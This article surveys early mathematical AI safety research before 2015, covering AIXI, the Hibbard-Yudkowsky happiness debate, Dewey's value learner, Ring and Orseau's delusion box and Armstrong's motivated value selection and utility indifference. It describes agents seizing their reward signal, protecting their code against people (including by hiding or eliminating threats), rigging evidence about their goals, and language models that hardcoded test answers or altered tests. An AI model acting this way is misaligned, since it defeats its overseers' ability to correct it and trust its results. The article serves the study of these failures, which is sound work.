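# Early mathematical approaches to making self-improving AI safe, before 2015

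## Self-improving agents and how they were modelled before 2015

Between about 2001 and 2014, a small group of researchers used mathematics to study how people could keep control of an artificial intelligence (AI) that can rewrite itself. No powerful system of this kind existed, so they reasoned about idealized agents. In this literature, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses its actions by some rule. A self-modification is a change that an agent makes to its own code, goal or rule for choosing actions. The resulting agent is called its successor, as is any new agent that the first one builds. Engineers normally test a machine before they rely on it, but a machine that can improve its own design may become far more capable than the version they tested, and the tests do not guarantee that it will still pursue the same goal.

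### From Good's argument to a mathematical theory

The best-known early statement of the problem is Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

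Good also discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He saw this as no great obstacle, since the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. Docility therefore has to last through self-modification as well as the building of new machines. The argument does not establish how fast improvement would be. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the process could be slow or level off. The safety problem does not depend on speed, because after even one round of improvement the machine in use is no longer the one that people tested.

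For decades after Good, most writing on the subject stayed speculative. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2001 it published his book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, on the design of benevolent goal systems. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, began publishing on the ethical design of AI the same year. Historians and participants disagree somewhat about how mathematical this early work was. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, credits Yudkowsky's writing for the institute with a shift towards a decision-theoretic, mathematical treatment. Hibbard (2012), in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, lists his own 2001 paper and a 2004 work by Yudkowsky in a body of writing that he calls mostly "closely reasoned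 but not mathematical". Hibbard's description seems more accurate if mathematics means theorems about a fully defined agent.

Marcus Hutter, who was not primarily working on safety, introduced the first agent of that kind to matter for this subject in a report in March 2000. The agent, AIXI, is ideal and uncomputable. Hutter developed it at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano in Switzerland, and in a 2005 book. In 2009 Jürgen Schmidhuber published an analysis of agents that can rewrite their own code, centred on a design called the Gödel machine. In 2011, three papers at AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence, used the mathematics of rational agents to study how an agent may fail its designers. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring wrote two of them together, and Daniel Dewey wrote the third. Hibbard replied with his own designs in 2012. Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky made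 different kinds of proposals in the same years, and the period ends with MIRI's 2014 research agenda.

### The agent, its environment and the value of an action

Most of these authors used the same definitions, which Hibbard's 2012 paper states compactly. At each time step, the agent sends an action a to its environment and receives an observation o, each from a finite set. The history h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ) is the sequence of actions and observations so far. Some program q produces the observations in response to the actions. The agent does not know which program this is, and its prior ρ(q) is the probability it assigns to q before it has any evidence.

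In the simplest case, where every program is deterministic, the agent discards each program that would have produced observations other than the ones in h. It weights the remaining programs by their priors. The probability of observing o after the agent takes action a, written ρ(o | ha), is the share of that total weight belonging to programs that output o after a.

A utility function u(h) gives every history a number between 0 and 1 for how good it is. A discount γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. Two equations then define the value v of a history and of an action:

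v(h) = u(h) + γ · maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

The first equation adds the utility of the history so far to the discounted value of the best next action. The second averages over the observations that might follow that action. Each equation uses the other, so the value of an action includes the agent's best responses to everything it might see later. After history h, the agent takes the action a with the highest v(ha).

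In a small example of how the equations work, an agent pulls one of two levers at each of two steps. The left lever always yields an observation worth 0.5. The right lever always yields an observation worth 1 under one program and 0 under another, and the agent assigns the first program a prior probability of 0.4. The discount factor is 0.9, and the utility of a history is the worth of its latest observation.

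| First pull | Observation | Probability | Best second pull | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 1 | Left, worth 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 |
| Right | 1 | 0.4 | Right, worth 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 |
| Right | 0 | 0.6 | Left, worth 0.5 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |

The left lever has a value of 0.95. The right lever has a value of 0.4 × 1.9 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 1.03, so the agent pulls right. This choice is worse on the first pull alone, with an expected utility of 0.4 against 0.5. Its total value is higher because the agent learns which program it faces and can use that knowledge on the second pull. The designer does not have to add a separate instruction to explore.

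### AIXI

The prior of 0.4 in the two-lever example was arbitrary. Hutter wanted a prior for an agent whose designer knows nothing about the environment, and he chose one that favours simplicity. AIXI considers every program that could be the environment and gives a program q of length |q| bits the weight 2^(−|q|), so each additional bit halves the weight. If the program in which the right lever gives a reward is one bit longer than the other program, its prior falls to 1/3, the value of pulling right falls to about 0.93, and the agent pulls left.

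Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traced the parts of the theory to older ideas: Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, Ockham's preference for the simplest, Bayes's rule for updating and Richard Bellman's equation for planning ahead. Ray Solomonoff combined the first three into a theory of prediction in 1964. Hutter added actions and made AIXI a reward agent. Each observation includes a number, the reward, and AIXI maximizes the expected sum of rewards up to some horizon. In the notation above, u(h) is the latest reward. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, compare AIXI to an idealized chess computer that considers every combination of moves, except that AIXI must also consider every way the universe might be.

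AIXI assumes only that some computable probability distribution generates its environment. Hutter (2003) argued in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that this makes AIXI the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but he presented its universal optimality as a claim he expected to hold. He could prove only the weaker result that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and strictly better in one. AIXI could still do disastrously in particular environments, as Hutter showed with a simple example of two worlds. In one world, taking action 1 first leads to a reward of 1 forever, and taking action 0 first leads to a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the outcomes are reversed. Whatever an agent does first, it fails completely in one of the two worlds, and no amount of later learning can undo the mistake.

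AIXI cannot be run because its sum over programs has infinitely many terms, and checking whether a program fits the history requires running it. Some programs never finish, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. Hutter defined a bounded version, AIXItl, which performs at least as well as any other agent limited to programs of length l and computing time t per step. AIXItl's computing time is of the order t · 2^l, and for programs of only 100 bits the factor 2^l is about 10^30. Cruder approximations can be run, and one learned to play Pac-Man and noughts and crosses without knowing the rules.

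Hibbard instead dropped the infinite mixture and kept only the most probable program. His programs are finite and may use chance, and he scores each one by its prior, 4^(−|q|), times the probability that it produces the observed history. A program that simply lists the observations in a table reproduces them with certainty, so if it is n bits long, it scores 4^(−n), and every longer program must score less. The best program is therefore among the finitely many with at most n bits, and an exhaustive search will find it. The search would be far too slow in practice, but the result shows that the framework does not depend on infinite computation.

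Muehlhauser and Hibbard concede that some experts doubt whether approximating AIXI is a fruitful path to human-level AI. They argue that AIXI is worth studying because it was the first model of general intelligence specified completely enough to support formal arguments about whole classes of future agents. This defence is reasonable for results that follow from maximizing reward as such, but weaker for results that depend on how AIXI is separated from the world.

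Hutter modelled the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They exchange symbols on shared tapes, and each has a work tape that the other cannot reach. For this reason, Heinisch calls AIXI a "dualistic framework" in *Universal agents and utility functions*, a post from her time as a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute. All of AIXI's hypotheses are computable programs, but AIXI itself is not computable, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI. If an action rewrote the agent's own code, it could enter the calculation only through the observations that followed. The "max" in the value equation is calculated as if the same rule, with the same utility function, will choose at every later step. AIXI therefore has no means of representing a change to itself.

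A real machine has no such private tape. Heinisch points out that its hardware is part of the environment, and that a powerful agent would have to consider how its actions affect its own source code and data. Hutter knew that his examples were mostly bodiless agents such as predictors and gamblers. He noted that a robot that learns everything from scratch may work perfectly until its battery runs out, when it is too late to learn about batteries. Muehlhauser and Hibbard describe a 2012 paper in which Orseau and Ring let the environment alter the agent's memory and found that, in some such situations, the simplest agent that acts at random can outperform the most intelligent possible deterministic agent.

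### Choosing the goal and keeping it

Researchers in this period worked on two separate problems. The first was how to choose a goal that an agent's makers would still endorse when the agent pursued it with great power. The second was whether the agent would keep that goal after modifying itself.

The framework allows any goal, since u can be any function of the history. Hibbard stresses that the utility function expresses the agent's whole motivation, so the agent has no other motive to restrain it. He takes an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI that exists only to compute digits of pi destroys humanity to remove threats and gain computing power. Hibbard answers that a utility function that increases with human health and well-being would not motivate such actions. But someone has to write that function, and Hibbard cites a survey of the psychological literature which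 concludes that people cannot accurately state their own values. Giving the agent rewards avoids the need to write the function, but it gives a strong agent a motive for wireheading, which means tampering with the source of the reward or with its own observations. Dewey proposed that the agent should learn the utility function from evidence. Hibbard proposed that designers should define it on the agent's learned model of the world, and Christiano proposed that they should define it by what a hypothetical person would conclude after long deliberation.

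Keeping the goal would be hard even if the makers had chosen it perfectly. A reader of Heinisch's post gave a numerical example. An agent sends A or B at each of two steps, and its utility is 10 for AA, −1 for AB, 0 for BA and 1 for BB. With a fixed goal, it sends A twice and gets 10. But suppose a program swaps the utilities of AA and AB in the agent's memory between the two steps. An agent that does not foresee the swap sends A, and its successor then sends B, which has a utility of −1 under the original goal. An agent that foresees the swap sends B first, because its successor will then send B again. That outcome has a utility of 1 under the original goal, the best result still within reach. To find this plan, the agent needs a model of its own future choices, which AIXI lacks.

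In the example, the change comes from outside the agent. Schmidhuber, Orseau and Ring, and Hibbard asked whether an agent would choose to make such a change itself, and Yudkowsky studied what an agent would have to prove about a successor before trusting it. Ensuring that an agent keeps its goal does not reduce the need to give it the right one, because an agent that reliably protects its goal will also protect a mistaken goal, including against people who want to correct it.

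## Reward as the goal, and why a strong agent would seize the signal

A designer who gives an agent rewards still has to decide what triggers them. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a short column for a computer graphics magazine, Hibbard (2001) chose human happiness. He wanted an alternative to Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid a robot to harm people. Hibbard thought laws are always ambiguous and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes", so he preferred to give machines motives that would lead them to treat people well without being forced.

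### Hibbard's happiness proposal and the dispute over it

In this design, engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They then build the trained recognizer permanently into a more intelligent machine, which receives positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. The machine also learns to predict people's future happiness, and these predictions become part of what it values.

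Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He warned that a machine built to maximize average happiness might score higher when unhappy people die. If two people have happiness levels of 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, and the death of the second person raises it to 0.9. He also thought it very dangerous to give such a machine any values in its own interest.

In a May 2003 message to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, Yudkowsky objected that a drug that causes euphoria would satisfy Hibbard's recognizer, and so would an enormous number of microscopic mannequins. Hibbard (2003) quoted the message in his reply. The design would appear to work while the AI was too weak to replace people with mannequins, or expected to lose if it tried. In a 2006 draft of a book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether the galaxy would end up covered with tiny molecular smiley faces. The trainers can check the recognizer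 only on examples they can show it, but a powerful agent searches every outcome it could bring about for the one that scores highest, and nothing in the design guarantees that this will be a world with happy people.

Hibbard answered that this describes a simple stimulus-response loop, not an intelligent mind. He argued that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its behaviour. The model would link happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He said that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He also compared the machine to a baby, whose simple values about warmth, milk and smiles develop into a rich love for its mother. But a baby also inherits a human brain, and a machine that starts with only a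 recognizer may not develop in the same way.

The two men returned to the subject in June 2006. Yudkowsky's draft chapter had illustrated the problem with a story about a US Army neural network that was meant to detect camouflaged tanks in photographs but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never proposed using such networks. He also argued that engineers able to build a superintelligence could build a recognizer more accurate than any person, which tiny smiley faces would not fool. Finally, he complained that Yudkowsky had criticized an outdated idea. In a 2004 paper, Hibbard had replaced the permanent recognizer with one that keeps learning, reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognizes.

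Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that more intelligence would not help. He argued that the AI is its code, so it cannot reject that code even if the result looks foolish. Early in its development, the AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so its trainers never get to mark them as wrong. Once it can make them, the trainers' disapproval counts for little against the huge number of smiley faces.

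The main disagreement was over whether an AI that can tell two things apart will also classify them as people would. In Yudkowsky's example, which Hibbard (2006) quoted in an answer on 15 June, the training data are three human smiles, marked positive, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked negative. The AI later meets new human smiles and some smiley faces. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits all fifteen training examples, and so does a rule that accepts smiley faces too. Even an AI that sees every difference between a smile and a smiley face cannot learn from those examples which rule its trainers meant.

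Hibbard replied that people understand each other because they broadly agree on classifications. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn this consensus if its reinforcement depended on agreeing with people, who clearly agree that a smiley face is not a human. Yudkowsky had already applied his objection to this version, arguing that tiny speakers chirping approval might count as agreement.

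Hibbard was right that a capable machine could learn what people mean by happiness, but a machine can know what happiness is without being motivated by it. If the recognizer gives smiley faces the highest score, the machine will get the most reinforcement by making them, even if its world model correctly represents them as lifeless objects. Yudkowsky's example shows only that the training data do not exclude such a recognizer, not that training would produce one.

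In September 2012 Hibbard conceded a different mistake in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. He wrote that the AI would maximize its reinforcement by modifying people so that it could satisfy them more easily, and he called the smiley-face argument moot in light of this "true error". The new problem is in one way more serious, because it remains even if the recognizer never makes a mistake. If the AI alters people's brains so that they are content with very little, they may count as satisfied by any accurate measure. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals, gives the same warning about a machine that maximizes the satisfaction of human preferences, which might give people the desires that are easiest to satisfy.

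### Dewey's argument that reward replaces the purpose

Hibbard called his error an example of a general problem with reinforcement learning, and he credited Hutter's 2005 book and Dewey's 2011 paper with describing it. In that paper, *Learning What to Value*, Dewey started from the premise that if Good's intelligence explosion occurs, how well the world fulfils human values will depend on the goals of the resulting agents. He argued that, in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. Because people have other goals, such agents may work against them.

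The value equations for a reward agent contain the reward but not the designer's reason for giving it, so the agent does not take that purpose into account. Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 1 whenever a camera shows a clean floor, and 0 otherwise. People keep making the floor dirty again, so cleaning earns the reward on 60 per cent of steps, an expected reward of 0.6 per step. Taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens earns it on every step, an expected reward of 1. A robot that knows about both options will therefore use the photograph. It has not misunderstood its goal, because cleaning was only ever a means of getting reward.

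The designer can guard the lens or add a second camera, but each repair only changes which plan earns the most reward. A weak agent may never find a plan that earns more than cleaning, so it will seem to share its designer's purpose. A stronger version considers more plans, including ways around the repairs, so the weak version's good behaviour is poor evidence of how the stronger one will behave.

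Some early readers of Dewey's paper objected that reward agents are more flexible than this suggests. By choosing the right reward function and giving the agent suitable false memories, a designer could in theory make it carry out almost any finite sequence of actions. This is a good reply to the claim that reward cannot express a given behaviour, but Dewey's claim is about the real world, where a physical device has to deliver the reward and the agent may be able to interfere with it.

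### The delusion box

The term wireheading comes from an experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a bar that sent current through a wire to the reward centre of the brain (recounted in Hibbard, 2013, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*). In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave wireheading a mathematical form that also covers agents without a reward signal.

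Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment, which stands for the real world, and a delusion box between that world and the agent. One part of each action acts on the inner environment, and the other is a program d for the box to run. If the inner environment produces the observation oᵉ, the agent receives d(oᵉ). At first the program changes nothing, so the agent sees the world as it is. Later the agent can replace the program with any other and see whatever it chooses. The agent does not know from the start that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to consider the box likely enough for their argument to hold.

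They then compare four agents that plan in the same way but have different utility functions and weight future steps differently.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its latest observation | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal achieved, which can happen only once | Produces the shortest observations that satisfy the goal |
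| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Produces observations that it can easily predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Avoids using it consistently |

For the reward-seeking agent, let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it does not use it. Using the box is worth at least P, because the agent gets a reward of 1 if the box exists, and at worst 0 if it does not. Not using the box is worth at most rP + (1 − P), which allows for the best possible case, a reward of 1, if there is no box. The agent will certainly use the box when

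P > rP + (1 − P), which is the same as P > 1/(2 − r).

With r = 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. If honest behaviour earns more, the agent needs to be surer, so with r = 0.9 the threshold rises to about 0.91.

These figures are upper limits, and a real agent might try the box at a much lower probability of success. The calculation assumes an all-or-nothing choice, but an agent can often try something once and go back to work if it fails. Suppose the agent plans for 100 steps and honest work earns 0.6 per step whether or not the box exists. Honest work throughout earns 60. If an attempt to use the box works, the agent earns 100. If it fails, the agent loses one step and earns 59.4 from the other 99. The attempt is worthwhile when 100P + 59.4(1 − P) is greater than 60, which requires a probability of success, P, of only about 1.5 per cent.

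A goal-seeking agent also has reason to use the box, because Ring and Orseau define its goal by its observations, which the box can fake. The agent prefers to succeed early, since each step of delay halves the value of success. If it can fake success in 3 observations and real success takes 10 actions, faking is worth at least P · 2⁻³ and real success is worth 2⁻¹⁰. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 per cent. The argument requires faking success to be quicker than achieving it, which is likely for any difficult goal.

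The prediction-seeking agent would use the delusion box for a different reason, to avoid prediction errors. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the environments still possible, weighted by their probability, so an environment with a prior of 1/1024 takes about ten errors to identify. If all environments containing a delusion box have a combined prior of 1/16, the agent needs only about four errors to become fairly sure that there is a box, well before it knows which environment it is in. Learning the rest would take more errors, which the agent can avoid by programming the box to produce a simple sequence and observing that from then on instead of the world.

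Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone. Its utility rises as fewer environments remain compatible with its history, and it learns nothing about which box-containing environment it is in from observations it has programmed itself. In the same example, the total probability of the remaining environments cannot fall below 1/16 while the agent uses the box, but the agent can reduce it towards 1/1024 by observing the world. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning agent to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

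This conclusion does not follow if the aim is safety. The agent behaves as its designers intended only in that it does seek knowledge. Its utility function includes nothing about human welfare, and people are among the most complicated things it could experiment on. It may also have a weakness in worlds with chance events, which the paper's deterministic environments exclude. In *AIXIJS*, a thesis on software that runs small versions of AIXI and related agents, Aslanides (2016) tested agents that seek unpredictable observations. Two of them became stuck on a source of random noise and stopped exploring, while a third, which used a different measure of information, explored normally.

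Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems with proofs. Hibbard also said that the arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. The reward-seeking case is still hard to dispute under their assumptions, since the agent can give itself the highest possible reward. The results for the other agents depend more on details such as how the goal-seeking agent discounts delay. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard disputed how far the conclusion extends, arguing that agents can avoid self-delusion if their utility depends on a learned model of the world and not directly on their observations.

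### Why an agent with maximum reward could still be dangerous

A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box may not be as harmless as an addict who no longer cares about anything else. Ring and Orseau compare using the box to taking drugs, but they point out that this agent only needs to change the reward in its observations. It can leave the rest as it is, so it still sees the world and can reason about it. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, which blinds them to the world.

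In the second half of the paper, the environment can read and rewrite the reward-seeking agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the code is either the original program or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output a reward of 0. The original program can keep the reward at 1 while it runs, so the agent has maximum reward exactly when its code is intact. They find that the reward-seeking agent's best behaviour is identical to that of a survival agent, whose only goal is to preserve its original code.

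A reward-seeking agent that controls its own reward therefore still needs its intelligence to protect its code and, in practice, the equipment that supplies the reward. The people most likely to interfere with either are those who notice that it has stopped doing its job. Ring and Orseau list hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating among the ways a goal-seeking agent could reach a safe state in which to use the box. They do not calculate which of these an agent would choose. The exact equivalence holds only for an agent that already knows its environment, but they consider it reasonable to expect similar behaviour from one that is still learning.

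The desire to survive can also make an agent ignorant. Suppose an environment deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it will never take that action again. If the action later becomes safe, the agent will not find out. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a further conflict because they need to watch for danger but cannot while the box hides the world from them. The knowledge-seeking agent has to survive too, but it also needs to learn something new.

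Ring and Orseau note that the rule in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which allows a change to the code only when the machine can prove that the change is beneficial, would not prevent the agent from using the box. Benefit is measured by the agent's own utility function, and using the box is beneficial by that measure.

### Later demonstrations and trained models

Aslanides also showed wireheading in a running program. His agent was a scaled-down version of AIXI in a small grid, where one square dispensed rewards and another let the agent modify itself so that everything it observed was maximally rewarding. The agent could plan only six steps ahead. At first it searched for the dispenser, but when the self-modification square came within range, it went straight there instead. Afterwards it had no reason to prefer any action, because every action brought the maximum reward. The agent headed for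 the square before ever using it, so its model of the grid must already have included what the square did. The demonstration confirms how such an agent plans, but does not show that an agent would discover a way to wirehead by itself. It also shows that the same agent can look well behaved until tampering comes within its planning range.

Orseau returned to the problem in 2017 with a model that also covers accidental faults. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent whose observed reward may differ from the true reward because of a software bug or a sensory error. Without any plan to deceive itself, the agent may come to prefer a situation in which a faulty sensor reports the maximum reward but the true reward is small. They found that traditional reinforcement learning methods perform poorly in such environments, even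 under strong simplifying assumptions.

In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported many cases of reward hacking in trained language models, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Some models passed coding tests by writing the expected answers into their programs, and some altered the tests. These cases strongly support the claim that training on a flawed score can produce behaviour that exploits the flaw. They are weaker evidence that a strong trained agent will take control of its reward and defend it. Most of them resemble Yudkowsky's smiley faces more than the delusion box, because the scoring worked as its programmers had written it but measured the task badly. A model that changes the scoring code comes closer to seizing the reward channel, but that act alone does not show that the model has a lasting aim to keep its reward at the maximum.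 AIXI calculates expected reward whenever it chooses an action, whereas a trained model was shaped by past rewards and may pursue something else when people use it.

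## Learning the utility function from evidence

Dewey rejected reward as a goal because a strong agent can take control of the reward signal. In *Learning What to Value* he proposed an agent that does not know which utility function is right and treats its history as evidence about which one is. Later writers call this agent a value learner. Its makers don't have to write down the correct utility function, but they must specify how the agent should learn it. An agent that can influence what it learns may also have a reason to do so.

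### Dewey's value learner

The designer supplies a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule P(U | h), which gives the probability that candidate U is the right one after history h. An agent with one fixed utility function scores an action a by averaging over the complete histories h′ that could follow it:

value(a) = Σ P(h′ | ha) · U(h′)

The value learner also averages over the candidates:

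value(a) = Σ P(h′ | ha) · [Σ P(U | h′) · U(h′)]

The outer sum covers the possible histories and the inner sum covers the candidate utility functions. The LessWrong post *Value learners & wireheading* points out that the agent weights the candidates by the probabilities it would assign them if that history occurred, rather than by its current probabilities. If the probabilities were the same for every history, the value learner would be an ordinary agent with one fixed utility function, the weighted average of the candidates.

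Suppose there are two candidate utility functions, U1 with probability 0.7 and U2 with probability 0.3. The agent can take action A or B, and it can first ask a reliable person which candidate is right, but asking lowers its utility by 0.05.

| Plan | Utility if U1 is right | Utility if U2 is right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Ask, then take the better action | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

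Without asking, the agent narrowly prefers A. Asking is much better, because the agent can then take A if the answer is U1 and B if it is U2. It would give up as much as 0.27 in expected utility to get the answer.

Now suppose the agent can also make the evidence favour U1 whatever the truth is, perhaps by asking someone who always answers "U1". It then takes A. In every future under this plan, the agent is certain of U1 and A scores 1, so the formula gives the plan a value of 1.0. By the agent's present beliefs, the plan is worth only 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70, the same as taking A without asking anyone. The agent will still prefer this plan to asking the honest question, even if asking the biased question reduces the plan's value by 0.07.

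The honest question leaves the expected probability of U1 at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, although the actual answer will move the probability to 1 or 0. The biased question raises the expected probability to 1. If no action can change the expected probability, this advantage disappears. An answer that would be "U1" regardless carries no information, so an agent that took this into account would still give U1 a probability of 0.7 afterwards, and the plan would be worth 0.70.

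A designer can avoid giving the agent an incentive to cheat by treating the right utility function as a fact that the agent's actions cannot change, and applying Bayes's rule to everything the agent knows about how it got its evidence. The incentive appears when P(U | h) is a cruder rule, such as "believe whatever the operator says", under which the agent accepts an answer no matter how it obtained it.

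### Motivated value selection

Armstrong (2015) named this problem and analyzed it in detail in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. He listed ways a capable agent could get the answers it wanted without lying. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or use leading questions. It could also exploit the fact that people judge similar moral dilemmas differently depending on how the dilemmas are described.

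His main example comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it asks which function is right and acts on the answer, its expected utility should be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it does not ask, its best action is to cause three deaths, for an expected utility of 1.5, so a sensible value learner would ask.

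A small change to the formula reverses the choice. If the agent judges the results of asking by its present, evenly divided beliefs, it gives the cake it might bake a utility of 0.5 and the three deaths it might cause a utility of 1.5. Asking is then worth the average, 1, which is less than the 1.5 it expects from causing the deaths without asking. The agent refuses to ask because it expects its future self to act on values that it does not yet fully share.

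Scoring futures by the agent's future beliefs avoids this mistake but brings back the incentive to influence the answer. Suppose the agent has already worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking still leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent deliberately stays ignorant. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have given up some utility to get someone to confirm that the answer was "cake".

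Armstrong's remedy was "conservation of expected ethics". For any action, the expected later probability of each utility function must equal its current probability. Bayesian agents already treat factual beliefs this way, since an agent that knows it will soon be convinced of something should be convinced now. Under this rule, the agent that foresees the answer "cake" must already value cake, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

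Armstrong then showed that the principle is too weak. In his next example, the agent will be able to make three of one thing and one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A reliable source is about to tell it that the right option is the harder one, which would reduce this to 1. Cake and death each keep a probability of 0.5, as the principle requires, but the agent still has a reason to avoid the source. He therefore required the expected probability to stay the same given any fact, including which option is easier. The agent must then already believe that if death is easy, death is not the right value.

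This stronger condition removes the incentive, but Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that satisfies it, and he thought it might be too strict to be useful. It also removes any special desire to learn about values, so the agent would ask about them only when an answer could improve its decisions. Making the agent more curious than that would violate the condition.

### What makes a learning process safe from influence

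*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) made the difference between the two conditions clearer. "Online" here means that the agent learns its goal and pursues it at the same time. By then, researchers were training agents on reward functions learned from human feedback. If such an agent is already acting on what it has learned, it can optimize the feedback itself. In one of the paper's examples, an algorithm nominally asks a user for a password but has an incentive to reveal it, because correct input indirectly earns it reward.

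The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker goal is easier to satisfy, so it yields 10, while the doctor goal yields 1. The child's ability to influence its own goal depends on what it believes about its parents.

| The child's beliefs | Type of learning process | What asking does |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer, but the child does not know which | Uninfluenceable | Reveals a fact that was already settled |
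| The parents' answers are independent, with even odds for each career | Unriggable but influenceable | Leaves the odds even, but may settle the goal by the choice of parent |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | Lets the child choose its own goal |

A process is unriggable if the agent's behaviour cannot change the expected reward function, and uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines which reward function is right. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the second row shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. In a world where the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child makes banker the right answer by asking the mother, or doctor by asking the father, so the environment alone does not determine the answer.

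Riggable learning can lead an agent to choose something that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose a child learns a banker's reward function by asking the mother and a doctor's by asking the father, and reaching the mother reduces the child's reward by 1. Asking the mother and becoming a banker yields 9, while asking the father and becoming a doctor yields 1, so the child asks the mother. But asking the father scores higher under both reward functions, by 10 to 9 under the banker's and by 1 to 0 under the doctor's.

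An unriggable process can still be perverse. The paper describes a chess agent that will play white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails, with the goal of winning for its side. Before the toss, it can swap the goals but not the sides, so that it would aim for its opponent to win. Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not it swaps them, so the process is unriggable. The agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

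Armstrong and colleagues prove that the two properties become equivalent, in expectation, if the set of possible environments is large enough. Their "counterfactual" method makes any learning process uninfluenceable by using the goal the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. Both results concern only manipulation. Even if nobody can influence what an agent learns, it may still learn a bad goal if its designers have misdescribed what counts as evidence.

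### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) had earlier tried to make an agent stop caring about one event without having to understand the rest of its goal. The motivating example is a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would take control of the detonator before defecting. If it were indifferent to the explosion, it would have no reason to do so.

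Let u be the AI's utility function and X the event, for example a quantum measurement that is almost certain to set off the explosives. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Let M₁ be the expected utility among those in which X happens, and M₀ among those in which it does not. To make the AI indifferent, the designer adds a constant c to the utility of every world in which X happens, so that M₁ + c = M₀. This gives c = M₀ − M₁, and the new utility function v is:

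v(w) = u(w) − M₁ + M₀ if X happens in world w

v(w) = u(w) if it does not

If X has probability p, the expected value of v is p · M₀ + (1 − p) · M₀ = M₀. This doesn't depend on p, so the AI gains nothing by changing p. If M₀ is 10 and M₁ is 2, for instance, every world with an explosion gets an extra 8. The AI still ranks explosions in the same order as before, since the same constant is added to each. The designer has to calculate the constant separately for each history, because the AI's prospects change as it acts.

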